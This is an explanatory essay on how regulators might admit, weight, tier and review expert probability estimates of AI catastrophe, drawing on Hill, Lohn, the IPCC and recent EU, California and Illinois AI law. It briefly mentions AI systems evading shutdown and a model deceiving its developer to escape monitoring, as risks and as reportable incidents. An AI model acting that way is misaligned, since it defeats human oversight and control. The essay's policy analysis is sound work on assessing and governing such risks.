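The arithmetic mean of all six estimates is 6.9%, so the activity fails if the regulator averages them. Without the employee's estimate, the mean is 3.3% and the activity passes. The geometric mean of all six (the sixth root of their product) is 1.2%.

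The geometric mean is so low because it depends on the ratios between estimates, so the unexplained remark has a large influence on it. If the speaker had said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would still be 6.9%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.6%. If he had said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the other five sources estimated. A regulator might prefer the geometric mean because the estimates span more than three orders of magnitude, but it would then have to screen very low estimates as strictly as the worst-case rule requires it to screen high ones.

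### What exclusion does

Exclusion makes a test into a condition that an estimate either meets or fails. Different conditions leave very different sets:

| Condition for admission | Estimates left | Arithmetic mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All six | 6.9% | 25% |
| Stated reasons | B, C, E, F | 9.6% | 25% |
| A forecasting record | B | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| A published model | C | 1% | 1% |
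| No financial interest | A, B, C, D, E | 3.3% | 12% |
| Stated reasons and no financial interest | B, C, E | 4.5% | 12% |

Each condition sounds reasonable on its own. If the regulator averages the estimates, the activity fails under the first two rows and passes under the other four. Under the worst-case rule, the activity passes only if the regulator requires a forecasting record or a published model.

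Those two conditions also remove all the disagreement, because they leave only one of the six estimates, 0.4%. The regulator learns nothing about AI by discarding the other five, so the resulting range looks more precise than the evidence justifies.

Excluding an estimate makes sense when it is so weak that the regulator can't use any of it. The interview remark is an example, because nobody can examine it or find out what the speaker meant. In *Climate Change Assessments*, a paper on how climate policy should use expert findings, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill write that a decision-maker who relies on other people's opinions need consider only those in which she has some confidence, not every opinion the evidence allows.

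The case for excluding the survey median is weaker. Nobody can defend the figure of 3%, but it shows roughly where opinion in the field lies.

The misuse model covers only one route to catastrophe, so the regulator should not treat it as an alternative to the estimates of total risk. If its 1% is right, the total risk is at least 1%, and the superforecasters' 0.4% must be too low. The regulator should keep the model as an estimate of the risk from misuse and ask someone to estimate the risk from other routes.

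### Weights

In a weighted average, each estimate *p*ᵢ counts in proportion to its weight *w*ᵢ:

*A* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Excluding an estimate is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Suppose the regulator weights the employee's estimate by *w* because of her financial interest, and each of the other five by 1. The average is then (16.41 + 25*w*) / (5 + *w*) per cent, which is below 5% if *w* is less than about 0.43. A weight of 0.4 gives 4.9%, and a weight of 0.5 gives 5.3%. The decision would depend on the choice between such weights, which nobody could justify from her share ownership. Cooke's method offers a better basis for weights, including a weight of zero for experts below its cut-off, but only for quantities that resemble its test questions.

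Weights have no effect under the worst-case rule. Unless the employee's weight is zero, the highest estimate is still 25%.

Confidence weights also prevent a regulator from being more careful when evidence is thin. Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, and a second has never been tossed. A person might give heads a 50% chance for both coins but prefer to bet on the first. Bradley and colleagues explain that she cannot express this preference by weighting probabilities according to her confidence in them, because this is equivalent to adopting a single averaged probability for each coin.

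People also know more about some subjects than others. Brian Hill, a decision theorist at the business school HEC Paris, points out that nearly all rules for combining probabilities give each person a single weight. In *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, Hill (2026) imagines two economists who must judge whether a rise in interest rates will have only a limited effect on both the labour market and real estate. The labour specialist gives a limited effect a 90% chance for labour and 10% for real estate. The real estate specialist gives it 10% for labour and 90% for real estate.

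Each economist puts the chance of a limited effect on both sectors at 9%, so every weighted average is also 9%. But their agreement happens to result from two large disagreements. If the committee followed each economist on her own subject and treated the two effects as independent, it would get 81%.

The same accident could mislead an AI regulator. Suppose an AI researcher gives a 20% chance that people lose control of a powerful system, and a 10% chance that this would cause a catastrophe. A specialist in disaster response gives 4% and 50%. Both arrive at 2%, well below the limit. If the regulator instead uses each expert's figure only for the subject she knows, the estimate is 20% × 50%, or 10%, twice the limit.

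A regulator that uses weights should therefore set them separately for each step of the argument. Hill proposes a more general rule, which selects the probabilities that depart least from the experts' estimates and penalises a departure more heavily on subjects an expert knows well. The people who built the misuse model could then have a large weight on misuse and almost none on loss of control.

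### Confidence tiers

Tiers let a regulator keep a doubtful estimate without using it in every decision. The idea comes from *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013), which begins with a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The meteorologists he consults disagree, but he accepts that the chance of the fumes reaching the fields is at most one in 100,000 and approves the factory.

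The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. Pollen is exactly as likely to reach the fields as the fumes were, but the possible benefits and harms are a thousand times greater. Under the standard theory of rational choice, the governor should approve this project too. He hesitates because he is not sure enough of the estimate to rely on it when so much is at stake.

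Hill thinks the governor is being reasonable. Hill's principle is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a decision-maker needs in a probability judgement before she relies on it. In betting terms, a person's probability determines the odds she will accept, and her confidence in that probability determines how much money she will risk at those odds.

He illustrates this with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at least 990,000 are blue, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are red. One bet pays $10 million if the governor draws a blue ball and costs $1 billion if he draws a red one. If he relies only on what he knows for certain, the chance of red could be as high as 1%, and the bet would then lose $100,000 on average. A second bet has stakes a thousand times smaller. If he trusts his advisers for this one, the chance of red is at most one in 100,000, and he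 gains at least $9,989.90 on average. He can sensibly refuse the large bet and accept the small one, whereas someone who used the same worst-case probability for both would have to accept both or refuse both.

The formal version has three parts:

- **A confidence ranking.** The decision-maker arranges probabilities in nested sets. The smallest set contains only the best-supported ones, and each larger set adds some with less support.
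- **A cautiousness coefficient.** This rule assigns one of the sets to each level of stakes, with larger sets for higher stakes.
- **A decision rule.** The decision-maker applies an ordinary rule, such as the worst-case rule, to the chosen set.

A more important decision should take in weaker estimates, because the regulator can be more confident in a claim that still holds after less credible estimates are added. A claim such as "the risk is below 5%" holds at a given level of confidence only if every probability in the corresponding set is below 5%. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2018) compares the sets to a scientific community, with the leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers, and so on outwards. A claim deserves limited confidence if only the leading scientists agree on it, and a lot if everyone does.

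### The six estimates in tiers

Suppose the regulator puts the superforecasters in the inner tier because they have reasons and a track record. It puts the domain expert, who has reasons but no track record, in the middle tier. It puts the survey median in the outer tier, along with the employee, who in this version is the only person to have studied the system closely. It excludes the remark and uses the misuse model separately.

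It then considers three approvals with different stakes. The regulator could easily withdraw the first, could withdraw the second only at great cost, and could never undo the third. The same estimates apply to all three, so only the stakes differ. The last column gives the weighted average of the highest and lowest estimates, with a weight of 0.25 on the highest.

| Stakes | Tiers in use | Range | Highest | Mix |
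|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Inner | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Medium | Inner and middle | 0.4% to 12% | 12% | 3.3% |
| High | All three | 0.4% to 25% | 25% | 6.6% |

With a 5% limit, the worst-case rule allows only the first approval. The mix allows the first two.

Hill's method only requires experts to rank probability judgements by how much they trust them, without quantifying the differences. The regulator therefore doesn't have to defend a weight of 0.4 over one of 0.5, but it does have to defend the order of the tiers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no connection with estimates of long-run risk, so a strong short-run record is a poor reason to put the superforecasters in a tier of their own. If they shared the inner tier with the domain expert, the narrowest range would be 0.4% to 12%, and the activity would fail the worst-case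 rule at every level of stakes.

The approach also separates the experts' task of ranking the probabilities from the policymaker's task of deciding how much confidence each kind of decision requires. Hill argues that a fixed worst-case range mixes these tasks. If one official uses a range of 0% to 100% for an uncertain event and another uses 25% to 75%, nobody can tell from the ranges whether the second official knows more or minds uncertainty less. Similarly, if a regulator published only the range 0.4% to 12%, readers could not tell whether officials dropped the 25% estimate because it was badly supported or because they were willing to take the chance.

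Hill measures the stakes of an act by its worst possible consequence. If that consequence is extinction in nearly every decision an AI regulator makes, the regulator will nearly always use the widest set, and the tiers will make little difference. But Hill allows other measures of stakes, and he notes that irreversible consequences raise the stakes. One way to keep the tiers useful is to rank decisions by how easily the regulator could reverse them, as in the example.

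Adding tiers makes both approval and prohibition harder to justify. As long as the superforecasters' 0.4% is in the set, the regulator cannot claim with confidence that the risk is above 5%. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) treats a decision-maker as having no settled preference when her confidence is too low for the stakes. The worst-case rule resolves such cases by refusing approval. A regulator that does not use this rule needs another way to resolve them, such as a statutory burden of proof.

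### Confidence levels in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already attaches levels of confidence to probabilities. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, quotes the IPCC's 2021 findings on how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The IPCC had high confidence that the warming would likely be between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it would very likely be below 5°C.

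Bradley and colleagues found no case in which the IPCC answered the same question at two levels of confidence, and they recommend that it do so. In their illustration, the chance of warming above 6°C is less than 10% at medium confidence and less than 20% at high confidence. Readers could then choose between the figures according to how much is at stake in their decision. An AI regulator could similarly report, for example, that the risk is at most 12% at medium confidence and at most 25% at high confidence.

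They acknowledge that one group's "high confidence" may be another group's "medium", and that nobody has a scale for confidence comparable to the 0-to-1 scale for probability. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* is more critical. It argues that the IPCC could not coherently apply a related model, from *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018), and that readers might find the results unclear or misleading. A regulator can avoid part of this problem by defining each tier according to the tests an estimate has passed, instead of asking experts how confident they feel.

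### Belief, Plausibility and distrust

An expert who puts the risk at 20% seems to imply an 80% chance of no catastrophe. If the regulator trusts her very little, it has little reason to accept either figure. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends measures that track this kind of ignorance.

Lohn describes a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which he calls the Belief. At most four sides could have a star, so rolling one is possible to a degree of 4/6, which he calls the Plausibility. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides resembled the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

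For an AI catastrophe, an expert can divide 100% among her certainty that it will happen (*C*), her certainty that it will not (*N*) and her ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is 1 − *N*. If the regulator trusts her to a degree *r*, it multiplies *C* and *N* by *r* and adds whatever is left to her ignorance. This is the reliability discount:

Belief = *r* × *C*

Plausibility = 1 − *r* × *N*

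Suppose an expert assigns a probability of 20% to catastrophe and 80% to no catastrophe, and the regulator rates her reliability at 30%. Discounting multiplies both figures by 0.3, giving 6% and 24%, and leaves the remaining 70% as ignorance. The Belief in catastrophe is then 6%, and the Plausibility, which includes the 70%, is 76%.

The missing 70% does not count as evidence of safety. Similarly, if a witness who accuses someone of murder is unreliable, that weakens the case against him, but it is not evidence that he is innocent.

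Discounting an estimate therefore widens the range, while excluding it may narrow the range. If the regulator excludes the employee, the highest of the six estimates falls from 25% to 12%. If it instead trusts her at 40%, her single figure of 25% becomes a range from 10% to 70%. The table shows four of the estimates discounted at invented levels of trust, on the assumption that each source assigned all its remaining probability to safety.

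| Estimate | Trust | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview remark, 0.01% | 10% | 0.001% | 90% |
| Superforecasters, 0.4% | 80% | 0.3% | 20% |
| Domain expert, 12% | 60% | 7.2% | 47% |
| Employee, 25% | 40% | 10% | 70% |

The most reassuring estimate has the highest Plausibility because the regulator trusts it least. If the regulator compared Plausibility with its 5% limit, it would forbid almost everything, because even an expert certain that no catastrophe would happen could not bring Plausibility down to 5% unless the regulator trusted her at 95% or more.

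If the regulator instead compares Belief with the limit, distrusting an expert makes approval easier. The domain expert's Belief falls below 5% once the regulator's trust in her drops below about 42%. The choice of measure therefore sets the burden of proof, since someone must show that the activity is dangerous if the regulator uses Belief, or that it is safe if the regulator uses Plausibility.

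The discount makes no difference if the regulator converts the result back into a probability. Lohn's system calculates that probability as *C* / (*C* + *N*), so the expert with 6% and 24% returns to 20%, her estimate before the discount. A regulator that averages probabilities needs to use weights instead to reflect its distrust.

### What an expert means by her number

The same formula can give the same probability for very different states of knowledge. An expert who says 25% may be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of none. She may also be 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of none and otherwise ignorant, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) is also 25%. The plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

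Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration between sceptics, whose initial median estimate was 0.1%, and people concerned about AI, whose initial median was 25%. Both groups could in theory have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they did not know. Nobody asked the participants questions that would settle this. Their stated reasons suggest that they did differ in Belief, because the concerned group pointed to more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction.

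He recommends still asking for a probability, but also asking separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. A regulator could easily add both questions to its submission form, whether or not it accepts the mathematics.

### Combining two discounted opinions

The mathematics becomes much less reliable when a regulator combines several experts' estimates. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the rest of their certainty to safety, they agree on catastrophe to a degree of 3% (0.15 × 0.20) and on safety to a degree of 68% (0.85 × 0.80), and the remaining 29% is conflict between them.

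Suppose one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 15% and another at 20%, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule discards the 29% of the combined probability where they conflict and scales up the remaining 71%, so Belief and Plausibility are both 3 / 71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the experts had meant their remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, both rules would give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

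If two experts each put the danger at three or four times the limit, Dempster's rule can combine their estimates into a figure below the limit, as it does here, because it treats them as independent sources who each gave more evidence of safety than of danger. AI experts have usually read much of the same work, so a regulator should not treat them as independent. For people who judge the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a form of geometric averaging, which would give a combined estimate of about 17% for these two experts.

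He calls it an important shortcoming that the rules can give varied and even paradoxical results, and he says that no technique is always best. He also warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on the probability once they incorporate conflicting evidence. He describes both these measures and probabilities as "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and he wants policymakers to be equally sceptical of both.

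Lohn also doubts that correcting an estimate by a level of trust necessarily makes it more accurate. Analysts have had more practice with probabilities, although it may be easier to judge whether an expert is reliable than whether her claim is true. His main aim is to communicate risk better. A regulator faces the further difficulty that an analyst has to choose the level of trust, and a trust of 30% may be no easier to justify than the estimate it corrects.

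Hill has a different objection. Belief functions, the mathematical basis of Lohn's measures, are equivalent to a special kind of fixed set of probabilities. The usual decision rules for them ignore the stakes and do not separate what a decision-maker believes from how much uncertainty she will tolerate.

### Which treatment suits which rule

Weights are useful to a regulator that averages estimates, because changing an estimate's weight moves the average gradually. The weights should be based on performance on test questions where such questions exist, and should otherwise be equal. A regulator that doubts whether equal weights are fair can show how far it would have to change them to reverse its decision. In the six-estimate case, reducing the employee's weight by more than about 57% would reverse it.

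Tiers are the better choice for the worst-case rule. Weights have no effect under that rule, and exclusion is too blunt, because removing one estimate can turn a ban into an approval. With tiers, the 25% estimate stays on the record and counts in the decisions where a mistake would be hardest to undo. Exclusion is still necessary for estimates nobody can examine, since otherwise someone could block any high-stakes activity by saying 100% in an interview.

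The weighted mix of the highest and lowest estimates also works well with tiers, because a new tier can extend the range at either end. However, adding the remark giving a 0.01% probability to the outer tier would lower the mix only from 6.6% to 6.3%.

The reliability discount is most useful before the final decision. A large gap between Belief and Plausibility means the regulator lacks evidence on both sides, which is a good reason to order safety tests or commission another estimate. It is a poor basis for a ban, because a regulator can produce a high Plausibility just by rating every expert as unreliable.

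### Criteria before numbers

The six estimates can form 63 sets. With a 5% limit, the activity passes under 23 of them if the regulator takes the arithmetic mean, and under 15 if it uses the worst-case rule. An official who has seen the estimates can therefore find a set that gives the result she wants, and can usually find a respectable condition that selects that set. For example, she can stress forecasting records if she favours approval, or insist on stated reasons if she opposes it.

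This can happen even if she is honest. Someone who already believes that 25% is absurd will look harder for faults in the employee's argument than in the superforecasters', and will probably find some. This bias would have less effect if she chose the conditions before seeing any figures.

The regulator should specify in advance the list of conditions, what happens to an estimate that fails each one, which kind of average it will use, how it will set weights or levels of trust, and whether it will compare Belief or Plausibility with the limit. If it uses tiers, it should also state which decisions call for which tier. For climate reports, Bradley and colleagues similarly recommend that policymakers help choose the levels of confidence at the start, because that choice is partly a value judgement.

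Officials could also remove the final figure from each submission before they judge it. They can assess the employee's financial interest or the superforecasters' record without knowing the estimate. Removing the figure would work less well for the domain expert's argument, because anyone who reads her probabilities for each step can multiply them to get the final figure.

Rules fixed in advance will sometimes fit badly. For example, if a regulator's rules did not anticipate a model that covers only misuse, it might have to treat the model's 1% estimate as an estimate of the total risk, which would be a mistake. The regulator should be able to correct the rule, but it should then apply both the old and new versions to every estimate and publish both results. If the correction changes the decision, the regulator should have to show that it would have made the same correction had the estimate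 been 25% instead of 1%.

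## Who applies the criteria and how a decision is challenged

Even with criteria chosen in advance, two careful officials can read the same argument for a 12% risk and disagree about whether its reasons are good enough. Under the worst-case rule, whether an activity goes ahead can depend on which official's view prevails. A regulator therefore has to settle who judges each estimate and how people can contest the judgement.

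### Four possible deciders

An agency can let its own staff or an appointed panel of experts decide which estimates to admit. It can instead appoint a technical integrator, as in the studies of earthquake risk at nuclear plants, who would be responsible for the whole admissible range. Or it can rely on an international team of authors.

| Decider | Who appoints it | What it knows | How someone could capture it | Who can overrule it |
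|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | The agency's head, mostly through ordinary hiring | The statute, past decisions, companies' confidential filings | Political pressure, offers of industry jobs, control of the information staff need | The agency's head, then a court |
| Expert panel | A minister or the agency's head | The subjects its members cover | A slanted choice of members | The agency, which usually need not take the advice |
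| Technical integrator | Whoever commissions the study | The arguments on every side, learned during the study | Pressure from the sponsor, or the integrator's own opinion | The regulator, which can reject the study |
| International author team | Governments nominate, and a bureau or chair selects | Published research from many countries | Bargaining between governments, insiders who favour colleagues | Governments, if they approve the text, and any regulator that disregards it |

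Staff can check without special knowledge whether an expert has defined the event, given a date, listed the assumptions and disclosed any interests. They are less able to judge whether an experiment supports a 40% chance of losing control or a 10% chance. In a 2025 statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the European Union's code for advanced AI praised the staff of the EU's AI Office. But they warned that nobody there had the job of following the frontier of AI development, and they wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

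A panel can vote to exclude an estimate even if its members have different reasons, whereas an integrator has to give one set of reasons that covers every inclusion and exclusion. Critics of an integrator's decision therefore know whom to question and about what. But the decision also depends heavily on one person or a small team, and on the sponsor. At Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy, which wanted the licence, hired the contractor that combined the volcanologists' estimates. An AI company allowed to hire the integrator could choose someone known to distrust high estimates, so the regulator should appoint and pay the integrator itself.

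### Balance on US advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most panels of outsiders that advise US agencies. It requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do. It also bars the appointing official and special interests from inappropriately influencing the advice. Committees usually meet in public, and most expire after two years unless the agency renews them. Unless a statute provides otherwise, they only advise the officials who make the decisions.

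The act does not define "point of view", which makes the requirement hard to enforce. Consumer groups lost a 1989 case in which they complained that a committee on microbes in food had no consumer advocates. One appeals judge found the committee balanced enough, a second thought courts had no standard for deciding the question, and a third thought the committee was unlawful.

Officials can also bias a committee with a rule that looks neutral. In 2017 the head of the EPA barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees, saying the grants threatened their independence, but people who worked for regulated companies could still serve. In 2020 two federal courts ruled that the agency had not adequately explained the change. An AI regulator that excluded grantees of safety organisations but not company staff would invite the same complaint.

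It is safer to balance a panel on AI catastrophe by members' subjects and ways of reasoning than to recruit equal numbers of people with high and low estimates. Members recruited for their estimates would be there to represent those estimates, and might judge submissions by whether they agreed with the result. A panel could include both people who start from historical frequencies and people who rely on theoretical arguments, whatever figures they reach.

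California instead considered a commission that would balance interests. A draft of its bill SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The members would have been one person from a large AI business, one from a small AI business, an academic who studies AI safety, representatives of civil society and of workers, the president of the state accountancy board and the attorney general. Such a commission could represent the people a decision affects, but only one seat required research experience in AI safety. Legislators removed the commission from the bill on 24 August 2026, a change that the software industry group BSA welcomed.

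### How the IPCC chooses authors and reviews drafts

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors for the IPCC's climate reports, and the elected bureau of each working group selects them. The bureau must aim for a range of views, expertise and regions, and a mix of newcomers and people who worked on earlier reports. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Review editors, who did not write the chapter, check that its authors have properly considered all substantive comments. The IPCC publishes the comments and the replies. Its 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors and drew more than 78,000 comments.

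Under the rules, authors should describe conflicting views that have significant scientific support, even when they cannot reconcile them. A regulator could similarly check whether its own range omits any well-supported view of AI risk.

Review on this scale still lets errors through. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the error remained. Governments also approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them a chance to remove unwelcome findings. In 2014 they removed figures showing emissions by country income group from the mitigation summary, though the figures stayed in the full report. If governments had to approve a probability of AI catastrophe this way, those with large AI industries might bargain over it.

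The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives governments less power over its content. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over what it said. According to the report, some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others consider it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. The report does not give a probability of its own.

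That describes the disagreement fairly, but nobody can compare it with a 5% limit. An international team is therefore more useful for showing a regulator which arguments its range should cover than for deciding which numbers to admit.

### What AI law requires of risk estimates

None of the main AI safety laws in Europe, California and Illinois sets criteria for admitting experts' probability estimates of catastrophe. They mostly regulate companies' assessments of their own systems and the outsiders who check them.

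The European rules come closest. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. Its methods must be at least state of the art, but it may express the result as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate".

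The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. CSET describes the next step as comparing the risk estimates with these predefined criteria. But the code requires risk tiers to be based on what a model can do, with risk estimates as an optional addition, so a company can find a risk acceptable without stating a percentage. The company must add a safety margin for uncertainty, and the code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one thing to consider, which is a mild version of a track-record test.

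The code by Samwald and colleagues requires the company to justify its risk estimates to the AI Office and explain its assumptions about how people will use the model. The company must also forecast when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the forecast. These would be good conditions for estimates of the probability of catastrophe too, but the code does not apply them to estimates from outside experts.

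Its conditions for people apply to those who test models. Outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill, experience, and financial independence from the company. For a company's own testing teams, suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field. Someone could meet these conditions without having any skill in estimating probabilities.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as evading human control. When large developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also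 send summaries of risks from models they use internally to the state's emergency office, normally every three months.

None of these duties requires a probability. If a developer publishes one, the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would apply, but the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A regulator also could not compare the developer's figure directly with an expert's estimate of extinction risk, because the developer's figure would cover one company's models and much smaller disasters.

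Two newer California laws regulate the assessors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may audit AI systems for compliance with state law. Auditors may not have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and the state can remove them from the registry for violations. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they take part in the audit.

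SB 813, as the governor signed it on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire one. The agency must consider whether such an organisation can assess an AI system's risks and identify the methods behind its assessment. The company under assessment may pay the organisation, but the payment must not depend on the result. The same rule would suit an expert paid to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

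Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), starting on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must also send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of risk assessments for models they use internally (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The act also has requirements for publishing audit results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

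None of these summaries mentions a standard for the estimates themselves. A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its published procedure, so an auditor could find full compliance even if the procedure uses a poor method of estimating risk.

### A record that others can check

The law sets no criteria, so a regulator has to publish its own before it invites estimates. It should then issue a short reasoned decision on every submission, including those it rejects. The table outlines a possible decision on the domain expert's 12% in the six-estimate example, assuming she reached it by multiplying 60%, 40% and 50%.

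| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Tests | Passes on reasoning, knowledge and disclosure, but has no forecasting record |
| Decision | Middle tier |
| Main reason | Each step has its own evidence, and she answers the strongest objection |
| Effect on the outcome | In medium-stakes decisions, the highest estimate is 12% with hers and 0.4% without it |
| Dissent | One reviewer thinks the experiments support 10% for loss of control, which would make the estimate 3% |
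| Appeal | Within 30 days |
| Next review | In 12 months, or earlier if a listed event occurs |

The entry on the outcome should come last, after officials have decided on the tier. Readers can use it to see which decisions deserve the closest scrutiny. Here a 5% limit makes the expert's admission decisive, so a reader would want to examine the main reason and the dissent carefully.

A dissent is more useful if it identifies the step in dispute and gives an alternative figure. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has similarly proposed that outside evaluators publish a review of each AI developer's risk report and say whether they disagree with its overall assessment of the level of risk.

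### Who can appeal, and on what grounds

The expert who gave an estimate, the company whose activity is under review, and groups that represent the public should all be able to appeal. If only the expert could appeal, a lone academic whose high estimate was rejected might not have the time, and nobody else could act for her. People who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal.

The grounds for appeal should be narrow, such as showing that officials misapplied a criterion, relied on a factual mistake or overlooked a conflict of interest. The IPCC's procedure for suspected errors similarly excludes differences of opinion and findings that appeared after a report was finished. Without such a limit, a company could reargue the probability of catastrophe in every appeal. The appeal body should send a faulty decision back with reasons instead of substituting its own number.

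American agencies already have a related procedure under the Information Quality Act of 2000, which lets people ask an agency to correct information it has published and appeal within the agency if it refuses. The act has been little help to them in court. In a 2006 case about the government's advice on salt, a federal appeals court held that the act creates no legal right to accurate information. A legislature that wants judges to review the admission of AI estimates should therefore say so in the statute.

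The regulator should also have a rule that it will not approve an irreversible activity while someone is appealing the exclusion of a high estimate. This rule gives opponents of the activity a reason to appeal just to delay it, so the appeal body needs a short deadline and the power to dismiss weak cases quickly.

### What should reopen a decision

An appeal corrects a decision that was wrong when officials made it. New evidence can also make a sound decision out of date. The regulator should list in advance the events that oblige it to look again:

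- a forecast resolves that an admitted expert said would change her estimate;
- a serious incident, or a near miss, involves a system like the ones under review;
- a company builds a system with abilities that an admitted estimate assumed were years away;
- somebody discredits an experiment on which an estimate depends, or finds an interest its author did not disclose.

Suppose an expert estimates a 4% probability of AI catastrophe. She would raise this to 13% if AI systems evade shutdown outside a test by 2028, and lower it to 3% if they do not. If the regulator's limit is 5%, the increase would put her estimate above it, so officials should reopen the decision as soon as the evasion occurs. The drop to 3% would not change the decision, so officials can record it at the next regular review.

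A regulator needs to record the years in which the warning signs an expert predicted do not appear, because those years are evidence about the expert's estimate. If it reconsidered estimates only after accidents, experts would have many occasions to raise their figures and few to lower them.

Incident reports can supply some of the triggers. Under the EU code, companies report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents, and Illinois allows 72 hours. California's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception must be reported even if nobody is hurt, so a regulator could learn of a problem before it causes a disaster.

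A regulator should review expert estimates more often than its criteria for admitting them. If it could rewrite the criteria whenever an estimate changed, fixing them in advance would achieve little. The code by Samwald and colleagues makes a similar division. It requires companies to update the risk report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if events undermine the report's conclusions. The drafters suggested reviewing the code itself about every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases.

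### Experts choosing experts, or open submission

Recognized experts are often the best judges of who else is an expert, but they may prefer colleagues who think as they do. If a seven-person panel elects its own replacements by majority vote, four members from one school of thought can fill the other three seats with allies as those seats become vacant. The new members may all have excellent credentials, so an outsider would struggle to prove that anything had gone wrong.

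Open submission avoids this problem but rewards whoever submits most. When the US telecommunications regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million of them. AI systems now make it easy to write thousands of different arguments for the same probability estimate.

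Volume matters even under the worst-case rule, because each worthless high estimate is another chance for the screeners to make a mistake. Suppose each of seven panel members votes to admit a sound estimate 60% of the time and a worthless one 20% of the time, independently of the others:

| Votes needed | Sound estimate enters | Worthless estimate enters | At least one of 20 worthless estimates enters |
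|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 42% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 90% | 15% | 96% |
| 4 | 71% | 3% | 49% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.5% | 9% |

Under majority voting, someone who submits 20 worthless estimates has a 49% chance of getting at least one admitted. Requiring five votes nearly solves that problem, but the panel would then reject most sound estimates. Grouping submissions by their argument and judging each argument once is better. If all 20 estimates rest on the same argument, the chance of admission under majority voting falls to 3%.

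Grouping does not help against 20 different bad arguments, but these take more effort to produce, and staff can remove any that fail simple tests before the panel votes. Entrenchment is harder to correct. The table is based on the assumption that members err independently, but members of one school may all reject the same unfamiliar argument. Its chance of admission could then be close to zero, however sound it is.

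It is therefore better to let anyone submit an argument and to choose the panel separately, with sitting members having no say in who joins. The regulator could draw members by lot, for a single term, from lists of qualified people in each subject. Someone must still decide who goes on the lists, so a dominant school could keep some influence, but it could no longer hand-pick the people who judge its rivals' estimates.
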